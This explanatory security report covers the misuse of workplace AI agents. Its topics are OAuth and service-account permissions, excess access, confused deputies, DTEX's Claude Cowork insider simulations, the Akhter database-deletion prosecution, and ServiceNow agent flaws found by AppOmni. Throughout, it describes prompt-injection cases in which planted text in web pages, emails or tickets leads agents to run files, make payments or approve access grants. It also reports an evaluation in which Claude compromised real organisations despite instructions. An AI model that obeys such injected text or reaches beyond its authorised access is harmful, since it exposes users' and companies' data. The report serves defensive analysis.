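# Misuse of workplace AI agents: malicious insiders, excessive permissions and leaking integrations

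## What the agent ecosystem layer is and how agents get their permissions

A workplace AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as mail, databases and web browsers. Companies use agents to answer mail, look up customer records, write code and investigate security alerts. The employee who uses the agent, an administrator or the vendor who supplies it gives it access to the systems that hold the data it needs. Misuse occurs when somebody uses that access for theft, sabotage or disclosure. The person responsible may be an employee who has the agent copy files for a competitor, an outsider with a stolen credential, or a stranger whose email contains text that gets the agent to forward confidential records.

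Access makes an agent's failures more harmful. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* that many failures of a standalone model end at the text it generates. A chatbot without tools can produce a bad answer, but a person still has to act on it, while an agent with a mail account can send a bad email itself.

Most of this access runs through integrations, which are standing connections that let an agent read from or act in another system. The Model Context Protocol is one standard for connecting language models to outside software. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created for this standard alone in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of those tools can make changes in other systems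 as well as read from them.

### MAESTRO and its top layer

Security teams plan for misuse with threat models, which are structured lists of what can go wrong in each part of a system. In February 2025, the consultant Ken Huang proposed one for agents in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, a post on the blog of the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for industry. His model, MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and, at the top, the agent ecosystem, where agents interact with users, business applications and other services.

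Huang lists thirteen threats at layer 7. Several concern marketplaces for agents (false ratings, rigged registries, manipulated prices) and have little to do with an office, but four directly affect workplace agents. In agent tool misuse, someone manipulates an agent into using its tools in ways its owner did not intend, such as sending out the customer list with a mail tool meant for answering customers. Agent identity attacks target the mechanisms that establish which agent is calling and what it may do. Integration risks are weaknesses in the programming interfaces and software kits that connect an agent to other systems. Repudiation is the lack of a reliable log of an agent's actions, so that if a record disappears, nobody can establish whether the agent deleted it or at whose request.

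None of the thirteen entries names a malicious insider, a person with legitimate access who means harm. Tool misuse comes closest, but it involves someone manipulating an agent, and an employee who asks for data that the agent will hand over isn't manipulating it. Other threat models include insiders. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, lists them as one of five classes of adversary, but mainly means developers, who could plant instructions in an agent's configuration or switch off its logging. Surapani and colleagues list a malicious user who gives instructions beyond his authority and, separately, an insider who sets up overly broad credentials.

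Huang's placement of security agents is also odd. He assumes that companies also use agents as security tools and puts the threats to those agents in layer 6, which he draws as a vertical band through all the other layers. An AI SOC analyst, which investigates alerts for the team that watches a company's systems for attacks, therefore falls in layer 6, although it holds permissions and reads outsiders' text much as a sales agent in layer 7 does.

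Other analysts divide the layers differently. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) assigns the parts of a network-monitoring agent to layers 1, 2 and 7. In *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025) put the protocols agents use to call tools and one another in layer 7, and stored login credentials in layer 6. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a study of a payment protocol for agents, tampering with a tool's description can belong to layer 7, 3 or 2, depending on which object it changes.

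The layers are a way of sorting threats, but they have no sharp boundaries, and a real attack tends to cross several. Baek and colleagues, who reviewed 66 studies, explain that a single sorting scheme hides this because an attack may enter at one boundary, corrupt something at another and do its damage at a third. Huang came to a similar view in *MAESTRO Analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents* (2026), which applies his own framework, by then officially adopted by the Alliance, to incidents at both companies: "The threats live in the seams." For a workplace agent, the seams mostly concern permissions, meaning whose authority the agent carries from one system into the next.

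### How an agent gets its authority

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes the tools an agent can use, which product menus tend to show, from what the person behind the task has authorised. For example, an agent may have a working mail tool but no permission to send a particular document with it. In practice, an agent's authority comes from a user's logged-in session, an OAuth grant or a service account, and each sets a different limit.

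The simplest way for an agent to get permissions is through an employee's logged-in session. When she logs in to a web application, it stores a small identifying token (a cookie) in her browser, which sends the cookie with every later request. An agent working inside this browser sends the same cookie, so the application treats its actions as hers. The cookie doesn't restrict which tasks the agent can perform, so the agent can do anything on that site that she can, including changing settings and approving requests.

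Any narrower limit has to come from the agent's own software, and such limits can fail. In 2025, Mudryi and colleagues examined one such limit in Browser Use, a popular open-source browsing agent that let its operator list the domains it could visit. The checking code took the host part of each address and compared the text before the first colon with the list. An address with a permitted domain in its username field therefore passed the check, but the browser went to a different machine. The researchers found the flaw in a code review, built a working demonstration of it and rated it critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

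OAuth exists so that people need not share passwords with other companies' software. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, describes the earlier practice, in which an outside application stored a user's password, often gained far more access than it needed, and kept it until the user changed the password for everyone. OAuth replaces the password with a token, a credential that lets one application act in another on a user's or organisation's behalf. For an employee who connects a scheduling agent to her mailbox, the usual procedure runs as follows:

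1. The agent's application sends her browser to the mail provider's authorisation server, along with a list of scopes. A scope is a named permission, such as reading mail or editing files.
2. The server confirms her identity and shows a consent screen with the requested permissions.
3. If she approves, the server sends her browser back to the application with a code.
4. The application proves its own identity to the server and trades the code for an access token, often with a refresh token as well.
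5. The application presents the access token with each request, and the mail server checks it and returns the mail.
6. When the access token expires, the application sends the refresh token to the authorisation server and receives a new access token, with the same scope or a narrower one.

The agent never receives her password. The last step also happens without her and can repeat for months. Microsoft's consent page lists this lasting access as "Maintain access to data you have given it access to", and an application that gets any permission to act for a user gets this one too. Her employer decides whether she can give consent at all. According to Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy*, administrators can let ordinary users approve some permissions or reserve every approval for themselves.

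A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. Hardt's standard supports this through the client credentials grant, in which an application authenticates as itself and no user sees a consent screen. In Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow*, an agent likewise works without any user context, using permissions that administrators have granted. This suits jobs that run at night. But service accounts were developed for conventional programs. Surapani and colleagues observe that a conventional program performs the same operations on the same resources every time, whereas an agent chooses its operations as it runs. The administrator who sets up an agent's account therefore has to guess which permissions it will need, and granting extra ones avoids complaints later.

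The type of credential an agent uses also determines what investigators can find out afterwards, which is Huang's repudiation problem. If the agent borrows an employee's session, the application's log attributes its actions to the employee, but if it uses a service account, the log attributes them to the agent, and the person who gave the order is recorded only if the agent kept its own record. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a remedy, the on-behalf-of token, which lists the user and the agent in separate fields so that the receiving system can check both.

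### Excess access

Excess access is everything an agent can reach that its task does not require. If R is the set of things the agent can reach and T is the set of things the task requires, the excess is the set difference R \ T.

A hypothetical company's support agent runs on a service account that can read all 40 tables of a database. An employee with rights to 5 of those tables asks the agent for one customer's refund history, which is stored in 2 of those 5. The task requires only those 2 tables, so the agent has excess access to the other 38.

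How much the employee herself can reach depends on whether the agent checks her rights before it runs a query. If it does, she gets answers only from tables that are open both to her and to the agent. This is the intersection of the two sets, 5 tables, of which the task leaves 3 unused. If the agent makes no such check, she can reach everything that is open to her or to the agent. This is the union, all 40 tables, 35 of which she could not have opened on her own. (The sets need not nest so neatly. If one of her tables lay outside the agent's 40, the intersection would be 4 and the union 41.)

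Both arrangements exist in commercial products. Microsoft's delegated permissions, which an application uses on behalf of a signed-in user, apply the intersection. According to Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application*, an application with permission to read and update every profile in an organisation still cannot exceed the signed-in user's rights. Application permissions need no signed-in user and give access to all the data they cover. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes the union that can result, in which an employee with no access to a code repository asks the company's agent for the code and receives it. A shared OAuth connection has the same effect when one administrator approves it and the whole department uses it, because the token carries the administrator's rights.

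Narrowing access from 5 tables to 2 is harder, because the permissions would have to depend on the task, which OAuth scopes cannot express. Surapani and colleagues note that a scope such as "send mail" does not specify the recipient, the content or the purpose. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a user who sets a spending limit of $500 and asks an agent to pay $100. The limit would also allow a payment of $499, which the user has not agreed to. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes adding the agent's current session to the intersection, so that the agent cannot access a resource outside the session's scope even if the user has rights to it.

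T is hard to determine because it depends on the agent's plan, which the agent works out after it has received its permissions. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records on the company's own machines or send them to a hosted service, and only the hosted service requires permission to disclose them to another firm. T also shrinks with time. Once the report has gone out, the task needs no access, and every table the credential still opens is excess. Meanwhile, R tends to grow. Surapani and colleagues warn of agents that start with approval to read a calendar and later gain access to mail, files or payments without a fresh review.

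Telling the agent in its instructions to use only these two tables leaves R at 40. Huang writes that "a prompt is a claim, not a control," and cites an evaluation that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. The prompt told Anthropic's model Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfigured container had left the connection open, and Claude compromised real organisations in three runs.

Excessive permissions can cause harm even when nobody intends it. Patel (2025), in *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider*, describes an unnamed financial firm whose security agent received a vague instruction to gather context and queried payroll data that nobody had approved it to access.

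### Confused deputies and misleading text

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), the classic account of borrowed authority, long predates language models. It tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to the system's billing file, which ordinary users could not touch. Lecture slides from UT Austin summarize the attack: the user names the billing file as the debugging file, and the compiler overwrites the bills. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to make it.

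A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority for a person who lacks that authority. The user had given the compiler authority over the user's directory, and the administrator had given it authority over the billing file, but the compiler had no way to determine which authority a given request should use.

Surapani and colleagues describe the same fault in a modern agent. A user asks the agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but the read-only restriction is lost in the handoff. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The payment service can verify the caller's identity, but it cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email. The attacker needs only the address of the inbox, whereas Hardy's attacker needed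 an account on the machine.

The text in that message is a prompt injection, which is text in an agent's input that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. It works because the model receives instructions and other material as one stream of text, with no reliable mark of who wrote which part. Dehghantanha distinguishes direct injection, where someone types the text into the agent, from indirect injection, where someone leaves it in a web page, email or document for the agent to retrieve. In Dehghantanha's example, a user asks a coding assistant to find popular Python projects and set one up. An attacker has added a line to a project's description that tells any AI to download and run a certain file. The assistant reads the description, treats the line as part of its task and runs the attacker's program on the user's machine. Small design choices can make this more likely.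 Mudryi and colleagues found that Browser Use placed text from web pages at the very end of the prompt, and language models give extra weight to the beginning and end of what they receive.

Prompt injection is most dangerous where an agent combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. The untrusted content can contain an attacker's instructions, which tell the agent to send the private data to the attacker. An agent that reads customer records and strangers' emails but cannot send anything outside may give its user a wrong answer, but it cannot leak the records. An agent that searches the web and sends email without access to private data can embarrass its owner, but it has little to leak.

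The outward channel is the easiest of these to overlook. Mudryi and colleagues discuss a rule that stops an agent from reading a confidential spreadsheet and then posting a message with a link preview in Slack, a workplace chat service. The preview makes software fetch the linked address, which can contain the stolen data. Checking each action separately would miss the leak, since the agent may be allowed to read the spreadsheet and to post the message.

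In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) scanned an agent as a representative case. It could run commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications to outside services. Nothing between the model's output and those tools checked whether an action was allowed. The scanner was Leath and Huang's own product, and it examined code without a live attack. Even so, the agent's design meant that anyone who could steer the model could have had it query the database and send the data out through notifications.

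### Three routes to harm

Harm through a workplace agent can start with an authorised person who has bad intentions, with a stolen or flawed credential, or with an agent misled by what it reads. The invented support agent shows how much these causes differ. Suppose the agent's own software checks the user's rights before using a service account that can read all 40 tables.

| Who means harm | Tables within reach if the agent checks the user's rights | Tables within reach if it does not |
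|---|---|---|
| An employee with rights to 5 tables | 5 | 40 |
| A thief with the service account's credential | 40 | 40 |
| An outsider whose text the agent reads while it works for that employee | 5 | 40 |

An employee who misuses an agent doesn't have to trick it. Her instructions are genuine, so a prompt injection filter has no injected text to detect, and she can take the data out herself once the agent has collected it. Repurposing means turning an agent from its legitimate work to something its owner has not authorised. Useful agents are well suited to this, and *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) gives the examples of backup tools and configuration scanners, which already gather data a thief would want. The survey also calls the agent itself an "insider" because it works under a valid identity, but this blurs a practical difference. A company can question or prosecute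 an employee and find out what she intended, whereas with an agent it can only establish who or what started it.

A thief can present an agent's stolen credential directly to the database, which accepts it without the model being involved, so the agent's own check never runs. An ordinary token works for whoever holds it, unless the issuer has tied it to a secret key that the holder must also prove they have. In the Salesloft Drift breach, tokens stolen from one chat agent exposed hundreds of its customers in this way. A flawed credential lets an outsider in without a theft, because the system accepts weak proof that they are somebody else.

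An outsider who plants text for an agent to read has no permissions of their own. They gain the permissions of the user the agent is serving when it reads the text, or those of the service account if the agent doesn't check the user's permissions. To see any data, the outsider also needs a way for the agent to send it out.

An agent working in a user's logged-in session can also be tricked into giving an attacker separate access. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes tests in which browser agents in such sessions read a page containing a planted two-sentence note. In all 73 attack runs of the main evaluation without a defence, the agent then approved an access grant, or registered an address for automatic delivery of data, that the user's task had never mentioned. The researchers used their own server and invented accounts, so no real data was at risk. Against a real service, an attacker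 who obtained such a grant would have a valid token and would no longer need the agent. When the researchers told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, that only the user's task could authorise a grant, 7 of 10 attacks on the consent screen still succeeded.

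## Insiders who direct agents: the Claude Cowork simulations and the Akhter prosecution

In June 2026 DTEX, which sells software for detecting insider threats, reported simulations in which its own researchers tested how far a dishonest employee could get with Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with the files and applications on a person's computer. The criminal case against Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter concerns a real attack. A US government contractor fired the twin brothers in February 2025, and within about an hour Muneeb Akhter had deleted about 96 government databases. He asked an AI tool questions during the attack, but the tool only gave advice and took no action in his employer's systems.

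### Two tests run from a phone

DTEX's *Detecting Claude Cowork Insider Threat Activity* describes a set-up in which an employee types a request into Dispatch, a feature of Claude's phone app. Dispatch relays the request to Cowork on her work computer, and Cowork carries it out there, using a Chrome plugin when the job involves a website. She can be away from the office while this happens.

The researchers ran several simulations and described two in detail. In the longer one, the agent moved information from Salesforce, a service in which companies keep records of their customers and sales, into an email:

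1. A researcher sent the request from the phone.
2. Cowork received it on the computer and passed commands to the browser plugin.
3. The plugin opened Salesforce and turned to Agentforce, Salesforce's own AI feature.
4. Agentforce summarised the "at-risk opportunities", meaning the deals that the company might lose, and copied the summary to the clipboard.
5. Cowork opened Outlook, created a draft email and pasted the summary into it.

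This took 24 minutes, and the draft was not sent. Such a summary would be useful to a competitor because it identifies customers who may be ready to leave.

The other test took 10 minutes. The researcher asked for certain files, and Cowork packed them into a single archive and transferred it through its own app. DTEX's monitoring software recorded the archive leaving the computer for the servers of Anthropic, Cowork's supplier. DTEX doesn't describe anyone later collecting the data from there. But a company that has approved Cowork can expect traffic to Anthropic throughout the working day, so one more upload wouldn't stand out as a transfer to an unknown server might.

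### Why the tests needed no software flaw

In both tests, the researchers gave Cowork simple prompts, each a single request with no follow-up. Cowork could carry these out because its user could already do the same things. The researchers didn't break in or exploit a bug or faulty setting, according to CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat*, and their work has no entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws.

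Salesforce is the clearest example. A program that visits a business website on its own normally has to log in, and DTEX says such checks are often the biggest obstacle to automation. Cowork's plugin did not have to log in because it worked in the employee's logged-in session. When it used Agentforce, two agents from different companies were working on the same task. The researchers add that such handoffs fail less often now that Claude has its own browser functions.

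The agent could reach far more than either task required. The researchers list documents in SharePoint and OneDrive (Microsoft's file storage services), Outlook mail, all the Salesforce data open to Agentforce, and any file on the computer that the user could open. The first task needed only one group of sales records and the ability to write a draft. The excess access helps a dishonest employee less than it would help an outside thief, because she could already open those files herself, but the agent will go through them for her.

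The request also does not have to look suspicious. A sales manager preparing for a meeting could ask for the same summary in the same sort of draft email and send it to a colleague. A model can refuse when someone announces a theft, but a request for a sales summary gives it no reason to refuse. The malicious request differs in who will receive the email and why, and the employee does not have to reveal either before the draft is ready.

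Alex Desmond, DTEX's director of insider threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that he also worries about people who take a job in order to steal. Western technology companies have received large numbers of applications from workers who secretly serve the North Korean government. A company that hires one gives that person a legitimate account and, if the computer has an agent, a tool for collecting whatever the account can open. Desmond did not cite a case of this happening.

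### Telling the employee from the agent

After a theft like this, investigators would have to find out whether the employee or the agent had handled the data, and on whose instructions. Salesforce's records would help little, because the agent used the employee's session. Cowork also runs under the employee's user account, so Windows assigns its actions and hers to the same owner.

DTEX found that the two can often be told apart by which program started which. Each time Cowork ran a task, the Claude application launched Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a recognisable set of options. Cowork also checked each time whether certain rival coding tools were running, which left a regular trace. The researchers could see no legitimate reason for this check and guessed that Anthropic was studying what other software its customers use. They identified fifteen patterns that the simulations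 had in common.

The browser plugin left the most informative evidence. The agent navigates a web page by sending Anthropic's servers descriptions of the page and its intended next step, such as locating a button or a text field. An analyst who can inspect those messages can follow the agent's reasoning almost word for word.

Other parts of the record were less complete. In the file test, the researchers could not directly see which files Cowork had read. Their records also attributed the new archive to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, because monitoring at that level did not preserve the name of the program that requested it. An investigator with only these records would know that an archive had been created and sent out of the organization, but would need other evidence to determine what it contained and what had created it.

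The original instructions were missing too, because the researchers had typed them on a phone, where DTEX's software could not read them. Without the instructions, the same traces on the computer could mean that the employee asked for the theft, that the agent interpreted a harmless request too broadly, or that it followed a prompt injection on a web page. CyberScoop similarly notes that companies that don't log prompts may be unable to establish whether an agent went wrong by itself or did what someone told it to do.

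| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce's record of the session | Which data the employee's account opened | Whether she or the agent opened it |
| Programs running on the computer | That Cowork was active at the time | Who instructed it, and what they asked for |
| The plugin's messages to Anthropic | The agent's steps and immediate aims on each page | Whether those aims came from the employee or from text on a page |
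| The prompts typed on the phone | What the employee asked for | Her reasons for asking |

Because of the uncertainty, a thief can blame the agent, and an innocent employee may have trouble proving that she never asked for the files.

In the advisory, DTEX warns that traditional detection tools can miss much of what agents do. But in the announcement of a workshop about the same tests, it calls agent activity "highly observable" and says that agents change how people work without changing how visible that work is. These claims can both be true if DTEX's product detects what older tools miss, which is also the company's case for buying it. DTEX does concede in the announcement that prompts sent from another device leave an "attribution gap". The tests suggest that a company with suitable monitoring can tell that Cowork was active, but not always who directed it or why.

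Even the first part becomes harder once a company approves the agent. If nobody is supposed to use Cowork, finding it on a computer is reason enough to ask why it's there. But if the whole sales department uses it, every ordinary task produces the same fifteen patterns, and DTEX acknowledges that alerts based on them become less useful. Analysts then have to compare the activity with the company's rules, for example by checking whether an engineer who is allowed to use Cowork for code has connected it to Salesforce.

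### How much the timings support

DTEX concludes from its simulations that an agent controlled from a phone can find data, gather it, take it out and cover the tracks in under half an hour. The two tests it describes support only part of this. The first ended with a draft, so no data went out by email, and neither test included an attempt to cover tracks. The researchers write that they did not aim to complete a full insider attack sequence because they already knew that some of the remaining actions, such as sending a drafted email, were possible.

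Sending the email would have added only seconds to the 24 minutes, but it could have exposed the insider, because many companies inspect outgoing mail for confidential material. The test stopped at a draft, so it shows that an agent can prepare such an email but not whether the email would have reached a competitor.

The researchers also did not time a person doing the same tasks, and somebody who knows Salesforce could probably copy a summary into an email in much less than 24 minutes. DTEX reports a single time for each test, so the figures don't show how much the duration varies between attempts. The company suggests that the file test was faster because it didn't use the browser plugin. That is plausible, but the two tasks differed in other ways.

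Desmond nevertheless told CyberScoop that attack times had fallen to between 10 and 30 minutes, adding, "Six months ago, that was a couple of hours." This is a company's estimate, and no published measurements support it. He was comparing the tests with the speed of outside ransomware criminals, so it isn't clear which work used to take a couple of hours, or whether a person or an agent was doing it.

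The agent's advantage in these tests was that an employee could send it one message and leave it to do the work. DTEX also argues that agents lower the skill an insider needs. This may well be right for harder jobs, such as writing database queries. The tests can't confirm or refute the claim, because summarising sales data and packing files into an archive require little skill anyway.

DTEX has a commercial interest in its findings, since the first measure it recommends to companies is its own AI monitoring product. This is no reason to doubt the basic demonstration, which uses ordinary functions of products anyone can buy and could easily be repeated by other researchers. But DTEX's claims about speed and danger need more support than two timed runs.

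### The Akhter brothers and the deleted databases

The Akhters worked for Opexus, a Washington company that supplies software to more than 45 federal agencies and stores data for some of them. Muneeb Akhter joined in October 2023 and his brother Sohaib in March 2024. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to commit wire fraud and to gain unauthorised access to government computers, and were sentenced to prison. Opexus told CyberScoop that its background checks covered seven years (*Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*). The convictions were older than that, but a search for the brothers' names would have turned up news reports of them.

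The misuse began before the dismissal. According to the US Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, Muneeb asked his brother Sohaib on 1 February 2025 for the password of a person who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that handles discrimination at work. The person had filed it through the EEOC's website, which Opexus maintained. Sohaib looked up the password in the EEOC's database and gave it to Muneeb, and someone then used it to access the complainant's email.

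Opexus learned of the criminal records later that month and dismissed both brothers in an online meeting on 18 February. Prosecutors reconstructed the rest of the afternoon in the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), with approximate times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 p.m. | Opexus disables Sohaib's Windows account; his remote connection also stops working |
| 4:55 p.m. | Sohaib tries to connect and fails; Muneeb connects and tells his brother that he still has access |
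| 4:56 p.m. | Muneeb locks other users out of an agency's database and deletes it |
| 4:58 p.m. | He deletes a database that the Department of Homeland Security was using |
| 4:59 p.m. | He asks an AI tool how to remove records of his activity |
| 5:44 p.m. | He asks it a second question of the same kind |
| 5:52 p.m. | The deletions end, after about 96 databases |
| 6:22 to 6:28 p.m. | He copies about 1,805 EEOC files to a USB drive |

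Many of the databases held records of public requests for government documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and some contained sensitive investigative files. Prosecutors also accuse Muneeb of stealing tax information on at least 450 people. Several agencies temporarily lost access to their systems for handling information requests, and Opexus says it helped its customers restore data.

### The access that stayed open

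Opexus had cut off one brother's access but not Muneeb's. Accounts differ slightly on when he used it. Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025) cites an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, which found that he was blocking other users from a tax database and deleting another agency's database during the meeting with human resources. In the indictment, his first action comes about five minutes after the dismissal. In both accounts, he could still run commands on Opexus's servers after the company had decided it could not trust him.

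Opexus has admitted the mistake but has not fully explained it. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that "the terminations were not handled in an appropriate manner", and the company has since given its human resources staff further training. In February 2026 Senator Bill Cassidy, chair of the Senate HELP Committee (2026), wrote to the chief executive to ask why Opexus had not ended the brothers' access immediately and what safeguards it had against data being deleted.

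Removing access promptly would probably have saved the databases, but it would not have protected the EEOC password, which Sohaib obtained while he was still an employee with a working account. That earlier episode is closer to what an insider might do with an agent, because a support agent connected to the same database could have looked up the record at his request.

### What the AI tool contributed

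The AI tool played a small part in the attack. Muneeb asked it for advice but ran the commands on Opexus's servers himself. The court papers don't name the tool, and CSO Online's *Fired employee sought AI help to hide deletion* (2026) presumes that it was a public chatbot. If so, it was not an employer's agent and held no permissions that Opexus could have restricted.

The order of events also limits how much the tool can have mattered. The first question in the indictment came three minutes after the first deletion, when Muneeb had already destroyed at least two databases. Both questions that prosecutors quote are about concealment. Prosecutors also allege that the brothers used AI when they did not know the database commands they needed, but they give no example of a deletion that depended on an AI's answer.

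Musa Ishaq, an analyst at DTEX, told CSO Online that AI "did not give them a new capability" because the brothers already had the access and the intent. He thought it saved them time by cutting several minutes of research to seconds. The technology analyst Robert Enderle was more alarmed and argued that AI companies should train their systems to recognise when a series of questions adds up to a plan for destroying evidence. He accepts that administrators have legitimate reasons to ask such questions, which makes his proposal hard to carry out. A chatbot has only the text its user types, and a fired employee can leave out that he has been fired.

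### The charges and the outcomes

The January 2026 indictment charges the brothers jointly with conspiracy and separately with other crimes, some unrelated to the deletions. Prosecutors say Muneeb took about 5,400 usernames and passwords from Opexus's network and used them to enter strangers' email, airline and hotel accounts until December 2025.

| | Muneeb Akhter | Sohaib Akhter |
|---|---|---|
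| Charges | Conspiracy; damaging a protected computer; obtaining information from a computer without authorisation; theft of government records; wire fraud (two counts); aggravated identity theft (three counts); possession of stolen login details | Conspiracy; password trafficking; illegal possession of firearms; witness tampering |
| Outcome | Pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud | Convicted on 7 May 2026 of conspiracy, password trafficking and illegal possession of firearms |

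Sohaib and his brother Muneeb both signed plea agreements and statements of facts on 15 April, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia in *United States of America v. Sohaib Akhter* (2026). The judge accepted Muneeb's plea, but Sohaib answered "no" when the judge asked whether he was pleading guilty by his own choice. Sohaib went to trial and represented himself. The judge let prosecutors show the jury an edited version of Sohaib's signed statement because he had given up his right to keep it out when he signed the plea agreement.

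CSO Online reported that by May 2026 Muneeb was disputing his own statement of facts and trying to have the charges dismissed. Sohaib faces up to 21 years in prison, and the court originally planned to sentence him on 9 September. The US Department of Justice's page for victims, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026 but does not specify which brother it is for.

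Prosecutors had unusually good evidence of who did what. They could match the commands to Muneeb's connection and to the times of his questions to the AI tool. They also had a recording of the brothers talking, because the two had left Microsoft Teams recording (Ars Technica, *Fired hacker twins forget to end Teams recording, capture own crimes*, 2026). According to the indictment, Sohaib said at 5:14 p.m., "They're gonna probably raid this place."

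The same case would have been harder to prove if an agent had deleted the databases. The charge Muneeb faced, damaging a protected computer, requires prosecutors to show that the defendant knowingly sent a command and intended the damage. If the agent had acted on a vague request to tidy up the server, its commands alone would not have shown what Muneeb wanted. Prosecutors would have needed the request, and perhaps also evidence that nothing else the agent had read could have prompted the deletions.

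### Confirmed cases and missing ones

The Claude Cowork simulations involved no actual crime, and no agent was involved in the Akhter case, so neither is a confirmed example of an insider using an employer's own agent for theft or sabotage. A security agent at an unnamed financial firm read payroll data without approval, but that incident does not qualify either, because nobody intended the agent to read the data.

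Collections of AI incidents need careful reading for the same reason. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers reports of harm involving AI. One entry, *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026), describes an engineer who went to prison for destroying a company's AI data. The monitor classes this insider sabotage as an AI incident, although AI was the target of the attack rather than the means.

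The figures on insider incidents that CSO Online cites don't separate those involving an AI agent from the rest. In a report by the security company Mimecast, 42% of organisations had seen malicious insider incidents increase over the past year. A Ponemon Institute study for DTEX put the average annual cost of insider incidents at $19.5 million per organisation and attributed 27% of the losses to malice and 53% to negligence and mistakes.

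This kind of misuse is probably still uncommon. Agents that can operate a whole work computer are new, and many employees don't have one. Insiders with technical skills may not want one. Muneeb Akhter deleted about 96 databases in 56 minutes using access he already had, and an agent that takes 24 minutes to draft an email would not have helped him much. Such an agent would be more useful to someone who has access to valuable data but doesn't know how to find or extract it. These people may only now be discovering what their agents can do.

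Poor attribution would keep the number of known cases small even if the true number were large. For a case to become public as agent misuse, the company has to notice the loss, recognise that an agent handled the data, trace the instruction to an employee, and disclose this or go to the police. If each step succeeded half the time, to use an illustrative figure, only one case in sixteen would become public as agent misuse. The others would remain undiscovered or be recorded as ordinary employee theft or an agent malfunction.

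The lack of prosecutions probably reflects both rare misuse and poor attribution, but these cases don't show how much each contributes. Comparing companies that keep complete records of prompts with companies that keep none could show this. The companies with records should find noticeably more cases if misuse is going unrecognised, but hardly more if it is rare. Until someone makes that comparison, the lack of prosecutions is only weak evidence that employees seldom misuse their agents.

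## ServiceNow's agents: a weak interface and borrowed privileges

The employee in DTEX's tests used an agent to collect data she could already open. In 2025 the security firm AppOmni found two ways ServiceNow's agents could give people access they didn't already have. Companies use ServiceNow's software to handle internal requests, such as repairing a laptop, resetting a password or creating an account for a new employee. ServiceNow has 8,400 business customers, according to SecurityBrief UK. The company's Now Assist products add AI agents that can read and change the records behind those requests.

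Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, found two weaknesses in ServiceNow's agents. The first, BodySnatcher, let an outsider without an account pose as an employee and give orders to an agent. AppOmni described it in January 2026, after ServiceNow had fixed it. The second, which AppOmni disclosed in November 2025, let a user with few rights leave text in a support ticket that an administrator's agent then acted on. Researchers demonstrated both weaknesses, and neither AppOmni nor ServiceNow has reported a real attack that used them.

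### An email address as proof of identity

Before ServiceNow had AI agents, it had a chatbot called Virtual Agent. The chatbot matches each message to a workflow, such as resetting a password or filing a ticket, and can do only what the workflow's developer laid out. Companies can connect it to Slack or Microsoft Teams so that employees can order hardware without logging in to ServiceNow.

When a message arrives from such a service, ServiceNow must verify the service and identify the employee who wrote the message. According to AppOmni, the service authenticates with a fixed password, known as a shared secret. ServiceNow then links the sender to an employee's account, and the chatbot acts with that employee's rights.

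Both checks were weak in the connections ServiceNow added to let outside software reach its AI agents. The secret was the same for every customer and never changed, so anyone who learned it could use it against any company where those connections were active. ServiceNow linked a sender to an account by email address alone, without requiring a password, a second factor such as a code from a phone, or a login through the customer's own system.

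An outsider with the secret could therefore write to the chatbot as any employee whose address they knew, including an administrator, without stealing that person's credentials.

Costello judged that these faults carried little risk by themselves. He found that an outsider could at most write to a company's support staff in an administrator's name and ask for a new account for a contractor. The request would work only if someone on the staff believed it. ServiceNow also sent replies to a preset address that the outsider didn't control, so the outsider couldn't see or answer any questions from the staff.

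### The agent behind the chatbot

AI agents made the same faults far more serious. ServiceNow had built a separate interface that let outside AI systems give its agents tasks, and it required a login. The interface turned each request into a chatbot message and placed it in the chatbot's queue, where an internal workflow started the agent. Costello found that he could trigger this workflow by messaging the chatbot directly, without logging in to the interface.

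A ServiceNow agent could run on a channel where no administrator had deployed it, as long as the agent was active and the user named in the message had the necessary rights. An outsider could reach an agent that nobody used as easily as one in daily use. According to AppOmni, people who worked with ServiceNow generally believed that an agent could run only on channels where it had been deployed.

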